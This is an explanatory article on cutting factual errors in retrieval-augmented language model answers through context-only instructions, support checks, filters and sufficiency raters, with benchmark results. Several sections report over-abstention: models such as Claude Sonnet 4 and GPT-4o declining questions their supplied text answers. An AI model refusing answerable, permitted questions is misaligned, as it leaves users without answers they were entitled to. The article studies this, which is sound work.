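# Reducing factual errors in language model answers by restricting them to supplied text and screening them before delivery

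## The three measures and how their effect is counted

A large language model writes text by predicting, one word fragment at a time, what is likely to follow the text so far. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing and retains many facts from it, such as capitals, drug doses and court rulings. Its knowledge has gaps, but its writing is just as fluent there, so it can cite an invented court case in the same tone as a real one. Researchers and vendors call this hallucination, but they use the word for two different faults. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world. An unsupported statement is one that a given text does not back, whether or not it is true.

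An operator (a company or public body that offers a model to its customers or staff) can rarely change what the model learned in training, but it can change what the model reads before answering and what happens to the answer afterwards. It can do this with three measures. A context-only instruction tells the model to answer from the text supplied with the question, not from memory. A flag is a warning on an answer that the supplied text seems to support poorly. A filter withholds such an answer, or removes the poorly supported part, before the user sees it.

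### One question, from search to delivery

Suppose a dishwasher maker runs a support assistant on its website, and a customer asks, "What does the warranty on my D40 cover, and for how long?"

The system first searches the company's manuals, web pages and notices and picks the few passages that best match the question. These passages are the supplied context, and this method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Later steps cannot recover a passage that the search missed. If the customer had uploaded the manual, the system would skip the search and use the manual as the supplied context.

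The system then builds the prompt from the context-only instruction, the passages and the question. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a typical wording of the instruction in their tests for *The FACTS Leaderboard*: "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context."

The instruction makes the model more likely to keep to the passages, but the model can still use model memory, which is whatever it can state from training alone. The instruction also provides a basis for abstention, which means declining to answer when the passages lack the answer.

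A separate program, often another language model, compares the finished answer with the passages and returns a support score, which estimates how well the passages back the answer. Some companies offer this step as a service. The example request in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* has fields for a candidate answer, a list of facts and a citation threshold, but none for whether the facts are true.

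In the last step, delivery, an answer that scores above the operator's threshold goes to the customer unchanged. The system flags or filters any answer that scores below it. A flagged answer still reaches the customer, so flagging helps only if people heed the warning. A filter may shorten the answer or withhold it.

### Truth and support

Say the search returned two documents, the current warranty page and an old brochure, and the model wrote four sentences.

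| Statement in the answer | Is it true? | Do the passages back it? | What an accurate support check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts three years. | Yes | Yes, on the warranty page | Passes it |
| The D40 went on sale in 2021. | Yes | No, it comes from model memory | Scores it low, although it is right |
| Online registration adds two years. | No, the company ended that offer | Yes, in the old brochure | Passes it, although it is wrong |
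| The warranty covers limescale damage. | No | No | Scores it low |

The check flags the sale date and the limescale claim because neither is in the passages. Of these two, only the limescale claim is a factual error. The check passes the registration offer, as designed, because the brochure contains it. A better scorer would pass it with more confidence. Removing the brochure from the collection would fix this.

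Worse, if the model had learned in training that the offer was over and said so, the check would give that correct sentence a low score because it contradicted the company's outdated brochure.

A model's published scores for truth and for support can also differ widely. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* rated 37 Chinese and American models separately on factual hallucination, which contradicts reality, and on faithful hallucination, which departs from the context. In its table, where higher scores are better, GPT-5 (Thinking) has 100 for faithfulness and 72 for facts, and OpenAI's o3 has 100 and 49. These are 2025 models and the scores will have changed since, but o3's perfect score for keeping to a text clearly did not indicate how often it was right about the world.

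Even a perfect support check can let errors through and withhold correct answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of one statement each (the figures are invented): 84 are true and supported, 6 are true but unsupported, 3 are false but supported, and 7 are false and unsupported. A filter that always judges support correctly withholds the 13 unsupported answers and delivers the other 87, of which 3 are wrong, so the error rate drops from 10% to about 3.4%. It also withholds 6 correct answers. Improving the scorer would not reduce the 3 delivered errors or the 6 withheld correct answers. Correcting the documents would remove the 3 errors, and fuller documents, or a model that keeps closer to them, would save some of the 6.

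Filtering on support assumes that unsupported answers are wrong more often than supported ones; otherwise it does not lower the error rate. In the example, 7 of the 13 unsupported answers are wrong, compared with 3 of the 87 supported ones. The assumption seems safe for questions about one firm's warranty terms, which a model will have learned little about in training. It is less safe where training covered the subject well and the documents are old or carelessly written.

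### Coverage and errors

Four measures describe how such a system performs.

- Coverage is the share of questions for which the user receives an answer.
- The delivered error rate is the share of delivered answers that contain a factual error. An answer with one false sentence among ten true ones counts as wrong.
- Over-abstention means that the model declines although the supplied context contains the answer.
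- A false block is a correct answer that the filter withholds.

Over-abstention and false blocks both leave the user without an answer, but they have different causes. The model over-abstains while writing, usually because the instruction is too strict or the passage is hard to recognise as an answer. False blocks happen after the answer is written, because of the scorer or the threshold. An operator who counts the two together will not know which part to repair.

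If customers ask 100 questions, the system answers 80, and 4 of those answers are wrong, then coverage is 80% and the delivered error rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Of all questions asked, 4% get a wrong answer, which is coverage multiplied by the delivered error rate (0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04). People quote both the 5% and the 4% as "the error rate", and the gap between them widens as coverage falls.

The 20 unanswered questions also need sorting. Suppose the model declined 15 of them and the filter withheld answers to the other 5. The model was right to decline 9, because the documents did not contain the answer, and the other 6 were over-abstention. Of the 85 answers the model wrote, 7 were wrong. The filter withheld 3 of those 7, along with 2 correct answers, which count as false blocks. This reduced the error rate from 8.2% (7 of 85) to 5% (4 of 80). Withholding 5 answers at random would have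 caught 0.4 errors on average. A filter has to beat that low baseline, but some reports of success leave it out.

A vendor's claim to have halved the number of wrong answers is therefore not very informative, because a system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, and makes none if it declines them all. At the same 5% error rate, the system above would go from 4 wrong answers to 2 if it answered 40 questions instead of 80. Customers who got an answer would be as likely to be misled as before, and 40 more would get no answer.

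A system can still lower its delivered error rate by declining to answer hard questions. If it answers only the 30 easiest, the rate may well be near zero. That figure would be accurate, but the system would be useless to most of the people who turned to it. A report of the error rate should therefore include coverage, and a comparison of two systems should either hold coverage equal or give both figures for each.

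Benchmark designers have solved the same problem in different ways. Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate next to it. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, counts an evasive response as a failure. If the 4 bad answers in the count above were unsupported ones, Vectara's method would give that system a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 80%, while FACTS Grounding would give it an accuracy of 76%.

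### How often models add unsupported statements

Both benchmarks test whether a model's response keeps to a text it was given. The results here date from the end of 2025, so they are a starting point and don't cover the newest models.

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples, and the second version, described by Cheng and colleagues, keeps the same prompts. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request that can be fulfilled from the document, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The designers asked their prompt writers to avoid tasks that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so the scores may not apply to an operator whose users want calculations from a contract.

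Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each response. Each judge fails a response if it finds even one informative claim that the prompt does not support. The judges also fail responses that dodge the request, such as a reply that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score of the 15 models, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. The lowest score was 29.3%, for o4 mini. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1, at 50.0%, scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Accuracy on closed-book questions was also a poor guide to grounding. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of those questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro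 76.4%, but their grounding scores were only about 7 points apart.

Even the best model fails on 26% of its responses, but some of these failures are evasions rather than unsupported statements, and the judges are harsh. Long responses also fail easily because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If a response has 20 claims and each has an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, only 74% of such responses will have no unsupported claims.

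Cheng and colleagues tested the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, on 320 responses that people had already rated. The following counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. People accepted 252 of the responses as grounded (79%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245 and GPT-5 accepted 205, an average of about 70%. People had also rejected only 46 of the 115 responses that GPT-5 rejected. If the judges err in the same way on the leaderboard, the true grounding rates are several points higher than the table shows. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, near the top. Models are known to favour their own output, and the designers used two judges to dilute this bias, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

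Vectara sets a narrower task. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks for a summary of each that is no longer than a fifth of the original. The prompt includes the lines "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The company describes hallucination as factually incorrect information, but HHEM compares a summary only with its article, so the rate measures how often summaries are unsupported by their articles, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article passes.

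The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara describes several of these as "thinking" models, so stronger reasoning evidently did not make models adhere more closely to the text. Rates rose with the length and difficulty of the article, and were higher for a chip manual than for a news story. Vectara sells both the detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it publishes no comparison with human raters beside these results, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the same work from inside the company and also finds that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict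 the text, even when the context is relevant.

Gemini 3 Pro fails 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% on Vectara's benchmark. The rates can differ because a short summary offers fewer chances for error than a long answer, and because only FACTS Grounding counts evasions as failures. The better guide for an operator is the benchmark whose task is closer to its own. An operator whose tool condenses reports might start from Vectara's range of roughly 3% to 14%, while one whose tool writes long answers to open requests should expect a higher rate.

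In real systems, the search may also return the wrong passages, and users ask questions that the documents cannot answer. These tests leave out both problems. Every model in both tests was instructed to use only the text it was given, so the benchmark figures already include the effect of one of the three measures. The judges counted the unsupported statements that models made despite this instruction.

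## Instructing the model to answer only from the supplied text

The context-only instruction is the easiest of the three measures to implement, because it takes only a few sentences in the prompt. The FACTS and Vectara benchmarks used little more than a line. Operators often add further requests, each addressing a different fault.

### The parts of the instruction

The central part of the prompt restricts the model to the supplied context, but this alone leaves the model with no valid response when the context lacks the answer. If a customer asks whether the D40 dishwasher fits under an 82 cm worktop, and the search returned only warranty pages, the model can't answer without breaking the restriction. Permission to decline gives it something else to write, such as "The documents don't say."

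An operator can also ask the model to copy out the relevant sentences word for word and then answer from those quotes. This places the few sentences that matter in a long manual close to the answer, and a plain text search can check whether each quote occurs in the document. The operator can go further and ask the model to cite a passage for every claim. The reader can then look the claim up, although a model can cite a passage that doesn't support it. The last common request is for the model to write out whether the passages contain enough to answer the question before it decides whether to answer. A separate program can make the same assessment before the model writes anything.

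Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends all of these except the reasoning about sufficiency in its guide to reducing hallucinations. For documents longer than 20,000 tokens, it advises asking for quotes first, and its sample prompt includes an instruction to report when there are no relevant ones. In another sample prompt, the model drafts a press release, looks for a quote to support each claim, and replaces any unsupported claim with empty brackets. Anthropic also recommends step-by-step reasoning, but as a general way to expose faulty logic. It describes permission to decline as a simple technique that "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurements for this or any other technique. It also warns that the techniques won't eliminate hallucinations.

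For the dishwasher maker, a prompt with all five parts might read:

> Answer the customer's question using only the numbered passages below. Don't add anything from your own knowledge, even if you are sure of it. First copy, word for word, the sentences relevant to the question. Then say whether they are enough to answer it. If they answer only part of the question, answer that part and say what is missing. If they answer none of it, write "Our documents don't cover this" and stop. Put the passage number after every claim, and remove any claim you can't match to a passage.

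The customer would normally see only the answer, and the quotes and reasoning would go to a log. The sentence about partial answers matters because many questions have two parts. If a customer asks what the warranty covers and how long it lasts, the model should still say three years even if the search missed the page on coverage. A prompt that allows only a full answer or a refusal encourages the model to refuse the whole question.

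### When the text and the model's memory disagree

Instructing the model to answer only from the supplied text matters most when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. The instruction favours the text even when it is out of date, as an old product brochure might be, so the operator is assuming that the documents are more reliable than the model on that subject.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether a model follows the supplied text or its memory when it isn't told which to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the two best-known results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and the models kept to their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models switched to it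 about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that after a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still describes the original person or place, which gives the model a clue that the name is wrong, while a passage written from scratch contains no such clue. This probably explains part of the gap, but the two teams also used very different models, three years apart.

Recent models mostly follow the supplied text, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about people, films and other subjects with encyclopedia entries, put one false sentence in front of each, and did not tell the models which source to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick did so about 85% of the time overall and 72% for the best-known subjects.

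In a separate run on 100 questions from the same collection, the prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document" and told the models not to use prior knowledge. All five models in the study then followed the false sentence every time, according to the main results (a note elsewhere in the paper gives at least 91%). The restriction could therefore raise the rate by perhaps 15 points for Llama, but by almost nothing for Claude and GPT-5.5, which already followed the text without it. These differences are approximate because the two runs used different samples of questions.

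The opposite instruction had a far larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and ignore the same false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered from that sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but Llama still did so 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. For at least some models, a one-sentence instruction can switch the basis of the answer from the supplied text to the model's own knowledge.

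The experiment can't show whether the restriction stops a model from filling gaps in the documents, which is what an operator most wants to know, because every document contained an answer to its question. Every document was also false. A limited search of preprints found no study that ran the same prompt with and without the restriction on 2026 frontier models, using both questions that could be answered from the text and questions that couldn't.

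The closest evidence from a smaller 2026 model comes from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which compares a "context-only reader" with a "plain reader", both running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. With clean passages, the context-only reader scored 71.1 and the plain reader 70.5. With passages that led to the wrong person or thing, the context-only reader scored −66.7 and the plain reader −63.9. Over all questions, the plain reader was slightly ahead, 22.6 to 20.5. If the restriction is the only difference between the two prompts, it made the model a little better on clean passages and a little worse on misleading ones.

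These results are better than those on FACTS Grounding, where even the best model failed about a quarter of the time, but the tasks are very different. Copying one name from a one-sentence document is easy. A long answer drawn from a long document has dozens of places where the model can add a plausible detail that the document neither states nor contradicts, and a test of direct conflict with the document doesn't measure such additions. Some commercial systems have also answered from memory despite the instruction.

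The models were also less likely to follow supplied text when it contradicted an answer they had already given. Jeripity Venkata had them answer from memory first and then showed them the contradicting sentence in the next turn. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, down from about 99% and 98%. The drop was larger for famous subjects, where Claude followed the sentence only 72% of the time. The prompts in this run contained no restriction, so it is unclear how much one would have helped. Searching the manuals before the first answer avoids this problem in a support assistant that would otherwise answer freely and search only when a customer pushes back.

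### What the restriction costs when the search fails

A model that obeys the restriction will decline questions it could have answered correctly from memory when the supplied text lacks the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions about well-known people and places. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and to reply "Not enough information" otherwise. The model declined in all 147 runs in which it was given three true but off-topic passages. It was right 83.7% of the time when it was asked the same questions with no passages and told to use its own knowledge.

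The model scored 77.6% with the passages that the search had actually found, six points lower than when it answered from memory. It lost points where the search had missed the relevant text. For example, it correctly named Colin Kaepernick's team from memory but declined to answer when it had the passages. The gap is weak evidence on its own, because the set has only 37 distinct questions and the run from memory had to use a different instruction, but the 147 refusals are stronger evidence.

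Restricting the model to the supplied text can cost it correct answers it would have given from its training, and the size of this loss depends on how well training covered the subject. The loss is small for a dishwasher maker's assistant but considerable for a general reference assistant whenever its search is poor. An operator can estimate it in advance by asking the model a sample of real questions without documents and counting how many it gets right.

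### Adding permission to decline

Fasolino's prompt combined the restriction with a rule for declining, so the refusals can't be attributed to either part alone. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) separates the two. It introduces GRAB-RAG, a test in which a model receives the same questions with four kinds of supplied context. Any change in how often the model declines must therefore come from the passages or the prompt.

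The questions come from two public collections, 500 from each. Natural Questions has mostly simple factual questions, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from two passages. Every prompt contains five passages:

- In the supporting condition all five are passages that contain the evidence, with repeats where the collection has only one or two.
- In the degraded condition three of them are, and the other two are near misses, which the search ranked highly but which don't contain the answer.
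- In the missing condition all five are near misses.
- In the misleading condition one is an edited passage in which a wrong name, date or number replaces the right one, and the other four are near misses.

A model should answer in the supporting and degraded conditions and decline in the others. For the misleading condition, a program edits the passages. In a passage about the singer Tami Lynn, for example, it replaced her name with "Anne Archer" and changed nothing else. The program could produce a usable change for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items, so the misleading condition covers fewer questions than the others.

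Setiawan ran three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, under five policies. The baseline is an instruction to answer using only the provided context. The second policy adds an instruction to decline if the context lacks enough information. The third is an instruction to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient before deciding whether to answer. The other two keep the instruction to decline and add a check of the answer against the model's memory.

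The table gives the share of questions the models answered, averaged over the three models and both collections. The column for missing passages is calculated from each model's published rates and covers only the questions that also have a misleading version.

| Policy | Misleading passages | Missing passages | Supporting passages | Degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | 58.2% | about 6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
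| With a rule for declining | 41.6% | under 1% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| With reasoning about sufficiency | 37.8% | 0% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| With a comparison of two answers | 13.3% | under 1% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| With a contradiction check on the passages | 14.0% | under 1% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

The baseline already contains the restriction, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the restriction itself. The baseline also gives the model some permission to decline, because every policy required it to fill in a form with a decision field that allowed either "answer" or "abstain". This may be why the baseline answered so few questions when the evidence was missing. Most of those answers came from Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, where it answered 27% of the time. The second row adds an explicit rule for when to choose "abstain", which reduced that rate to 1%.

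When the passages were misleading, the rule cut the share of questions the models answered from 58.2% to 41.6%. Of the answers they gave under the rule, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were right. The models knew few of the answers to begin with, which partly explains the 3%. Without passages, they were right only 12% of the time on the same questions.

The rule also reduced how often models answered fully supported questions, from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 378 cases, a model declined a question it had answered under the baseline, and 173 of those lost answers (45.8%) had been correct. The other 205 failed the study's exact-match test, which accepts only the reference wording after light clean-up. Of these, 134 shared at least one word with the reference answer, and a customer might have accepted some of them, so the share of lost answers that were useful is probably higher than 45.8%.

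Under the baseline, 43% of the answers to fully supported questions failed the exact-match test. Declining 378 of these questions at random would have removed about 163 failures, while the rule removed 205. The rule picked out bad answers somewhat better than chance, but if the remaining answers stayed the same, the failure rate among them would have dropped only to about 41%.

Whether the rule is worth the correct answers it stops depends on how often the search returns misleading passages. If 900 of 1,000 questions had supporting passages and 100 had misleading ones, then by Setiawan's averages the rule would stop about 17 answers in the misleading group, almost all of them wrong. It would also stop about 112 answers in the supported group, 51 of them right.

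The rule's effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the rule added, the share of questions that Phi-4-mini answered fell by 28 points for both misleading and supported questions, so the model declined more often whether or not the passage supported an answer. The drops were 14 points on misleading questions and about 6 on supported ones for Llama, and 8 and 3 for Qwen. Phi-4-mini alone accounted for about three quarters of the average drop on supported questions. On Natural Questions, Llama and Qwen still answered more than 70% of the misleading questions with the rule in place. An operator can't assume that a rule that worked well on one model will have the same effect on another.

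### Why reasoning and memory checks helped so little

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate at which they answered questions with misleading passages by a further 3.8 points on average. All of this reduction came from Phi-4-mini. Qwen's rate changed by a point or less on either collection, while Llama's stayed level on Natural Questions and rose slightly on HotpotQA.

This happens because the prompt tells the model to consider whether the context contains enough information to answer, and a passage that names Anne Archer as the singer does. However carefully the model reasons, it will conclude that it can answer. To catch the error, the model would need a reason to doubt the passage, and the prompt doesn't give it one. The prompt also made the models decline more of the questions they could answer from degraded passages, raising the share from 8.7% to 11.5%.

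Larger models haven't gained much from longer reasoning either. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) allowed Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before it answered or refused, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one point. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 declined to answer 17.3% of puzzles about family relationships without its reasoning mode and 32.3% with it, although each puzzle came with a short list of facts that settled the answer. General reasoning differs from a prompted sufficiency check, but it did not make GPT-5 any better at recognising that it had enough information to answer.

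The last two policies in Setiawan's study check the passages against the model's own memory. Both ask the model the question again without any passages. If the model declines or reports low confidence, the answer from the passages stands. If the model is confident, the first policy compares the two answers and declines to answer if they differ. The second uses a small classifier to judge whether any of the five passages contradicts the remembered answer, and declines to answer if one does.

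The comparison and the contradiction check both cut answers to misleading passages to about 14%, but they also withheld many good answers. With supporting passages, the comparison left only 33.4% of questions answered and the contradiction check left 54.7%. This follows from the 12% accuracy without passages, which Setiawan measured on the questions that also have a misleading version. A model that is usually wrong from memory, and confident about it, will often contradict correct passages.

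Setiawan confirmed this for Llama on Natural Questions by giving the contradiction check the true answer instead of the remembered one. Of the supported questions that Llama could answer, the check now blocked 1.1% instead of 30.5%, and it caught misleading passages about as well as before. With degraded passages it still blocked 58.3%, so the classifier also seems to misclassify near misses as contradictions. When the model's memory holds the same wrong answer as the passage, neither check can detect the error. Setiawan presents the two checks as diagnostic tools and advises against deploying them.

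For private documents, which the model has never seen, a check against memory makes little sense anyway.

The study tested small, compressed models from 2024 and early 2025. An audit of 200 edited passages found that 13% no longer made sense, for example because the edit had replaced an empire with a brewery. When Setiawan left these out, the models answered slightly more of the misleading questions, so the clumsy edits had, if anything, made the models look better. Frontier models may well be better at declining to answer when evidence is missing. There is less reason to expect them to resist a single false passage, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 readily repeated false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test.

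### A conflict that the model can see

Models do much better when two passages openly contradict each other. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with and without an instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Of the 50 hand-written test items, ten were answerable, and the other forty had missing, conflicting or off-target evidence, or came with pressure to answer confidently anyway.

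Without the instruction, the models answered when they should have declined on 30% to 50% of the items. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never made this error, and GPT-3.5-turbo had a 6% error rate. The change was greatest on items with conflicting sources. GPT-4o-mini picked a side in all ten of these without the instruction and declined all ten with it.

The results contrast with GRAB-RAG because Hintsanen's conflicting items contain both answers, so the model can find the problem by reading them. In Setiawan's misleading condition, the other four passages don't mention the answer, so reading them doesn't expose the error. Operators therefore have a reason to supply more than one passage on an important point when their collection has several. For example, a model can catch an outdated brochure more easily if it also sees the current warranty page.

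Hintsanen reports overall accuracy of 94% to 98% with the instruction, but four fifths of the items call for a refusal, so a program that declined everything would score 80%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable items, which is how the study arrives at a 10% rate of over-cautious refusals. One refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Hintsanen didn't vary the wording of the instruction or run significance tests.

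Another test used 100 general-knowledge questions with no context. Without the instruction, all three models answered every question. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. Weak models follow the instruction less reliably, which is one reason to test it again after switching to a cheaper model.

### Declining when the answer is there

The size of the over-abstention problem varies greatly from test to test. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) has 54 answerable questions about invented companies and products, so that models can't draw on memory. Each question comes with at least eight documents and exists in Japanese and English. The prompt told the models to answer from the context and to say when the context held no evidence. The team removed the documents containing the evidence for another 54 questions, and six more had contradictory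 or cut-off passages.

Over-abstention ranged from 2.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the two languages. A selection of the 15 models gives an idea of the trade:

| Model | Declined although the answer was there | Handled unanswerable questions correctly (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.0% / 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 60.0% / 83.3% |
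| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 90.0% / 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 80.0% / 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 78.3% / 86.7% |

Some models are better than others at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they wrongly decline fewer questions when told to answer only from the supplied text. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions and the worst at answering the rest. GPT-5 came within a few points of Claude on the unanswerable questions but declined answerable ones only a quarter as often. Claude's results suggest a tradeoff between the two errors, but Llama 3.1 8B was poor at both.

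Claude Sonnet 4 declined 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% of the same questions translated into English. Each question accounts for almost two percentage points of the rate in its language, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Every prompt included the instruction, so the figures can't show how many of these refusals it caused.

Itai and colleagues found that models often declined to answer when a long table was split across several passages and the passages were shuffled, even though all the rows were there and each piece repeated the column headings. Operators who keep tables whole, or at least in order, would avoid some of these refusals without changing the prompt.

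To make their test harder, Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer and introduced a defect into the question or the passages: an ambiguity, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false assumption, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Only the mildest defects leave the question answerable. They prompted each model to either answer or return a code giving the reason for its refusal.

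Among the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest with several documents, at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. This standard is too strict for an operator who mainly wants to stop false answers, because a refusal for the wrong reason still stops one. GPT-4o refused so readily that it answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

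The same GPT-4o declined one in ten answerable items in Hintsanen's test. Muhamed and colleagues used questions with small flaws and a prompt that listed six possible grounds for refusal, and either could have made the model more likely to refuse. The over-abstention rate therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and questions, so an operator can't take it from a published table. Customers' questions are full of small ambiguities, so a test that uses only well-phrased questions will probably underestimate how often the instruction makes the model decline questions it could answer.

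The model's explanation of a refusal is also unreliable. In RefusalBench, models tended to report missing information whatever the actual defect was. If the D40's warranty page and brochure contradict each other and the assistant replies that the documents don't cover the question, the customer gets no answer, and the company may write a new document instead of correcting the contradiction.

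## Checking whether the supplied text can answer the question

Before one model writes an answer, an operator can have a second model, called a rater, read the question and the passages and judge whether the passages are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system can search again or ask the customer a question before it writes anything. The operator can also replace the answering model without changing the rater.

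Telling a model to decline is often not enough on its own. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) instructed 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, and two of them declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions whose passages were sufficient.

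### What counts as sufficient

The usual definition comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

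For a question that takes several steps, the rater may combine facts from different passages but may not add a fact that is missing from them. For example, a rater who reads only that Bob's mother was born in New York can't tell where Bob was born. The rater can conclude that Bob was born in New York if the passages also state that Alice is his mother and that all of Alice's children were born there.

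Ambiguous text may need more context before it can answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille does. Passages can also be sufficient when the question itself is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks what sport Mia plays, and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count these passages as sufficient because they contain the answer whichever Mia the user means.

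Text can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. A search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and it returns the best matches even when the collection has no answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage on the meaning and causes of a 404 error is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

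Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which is whether the text supports one particular answer. The D40's warranty page is sufficient to answer how long the warranty lasts, but it doesn't entail the answer "five years". Entailment can only be checked once there is a candidate answer. The verifier in *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), for example, reads a candidate answer along with the question and the passages.

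The definition does not require the answer in the text to be true. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare with. The rater should therefore pass the old brochure on its own for a question about the registration offer, as a support check would, and Setiawan's passages with planted names would also pass. If the search returns both the brochure and a current page that contradicts it, an accurate rater should fail the two together.

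### How often the rater is right

Joren and colleagues' most accurate rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. They prompted it, with one worked example, to list the questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them one by one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. People had labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts without seeing the reference answers, and the model's labels matched theirs on 93% of the pairs. Without the worked example, the figure was 87%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text, which a live system can't do, matched the human labels on 81%.

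With only 115 cases, the true accuracy on similar material could be from about 87% to 96%. On other material it can be much lower. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ran the same kind of rater on GPT-4o over 11 collections of questions, and its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It did best on questions that link two facts from Wikipedia, and worst on longer chains of facts and on questions that require some inference, such as why a student was late to college.

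The rater also gave different verdicts on the same input. One question was how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and the text gave the band's 2004 earnings as $43.1 million "thanks to" the tour. The rater judged this sufficient on one run and insufficient on another, on the grounds that the figure might include other income. Jain and Garimella found that disagreement levelled off after about four runs, so they ran a small model five times, asked it each time what was missing, and had GPT-4o check whether the most typical answer was true. This raised accuracy on questions about BBC articles from 64% to 79%.

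On two stricter collections, however, the same method did worse than the simple rater until the researchers told the checking model to reject inferences. Accuracy on one collection then rose from 58% to 90%. Much apparent rater error is therefore disagreement about how much inference to allow, which an operator should specify in the prompt. A shop assistant can reasonably infer that a part sold "for all D-series machines" fits the D40, while a tool that reads contracts probably shouldn't infer anything.

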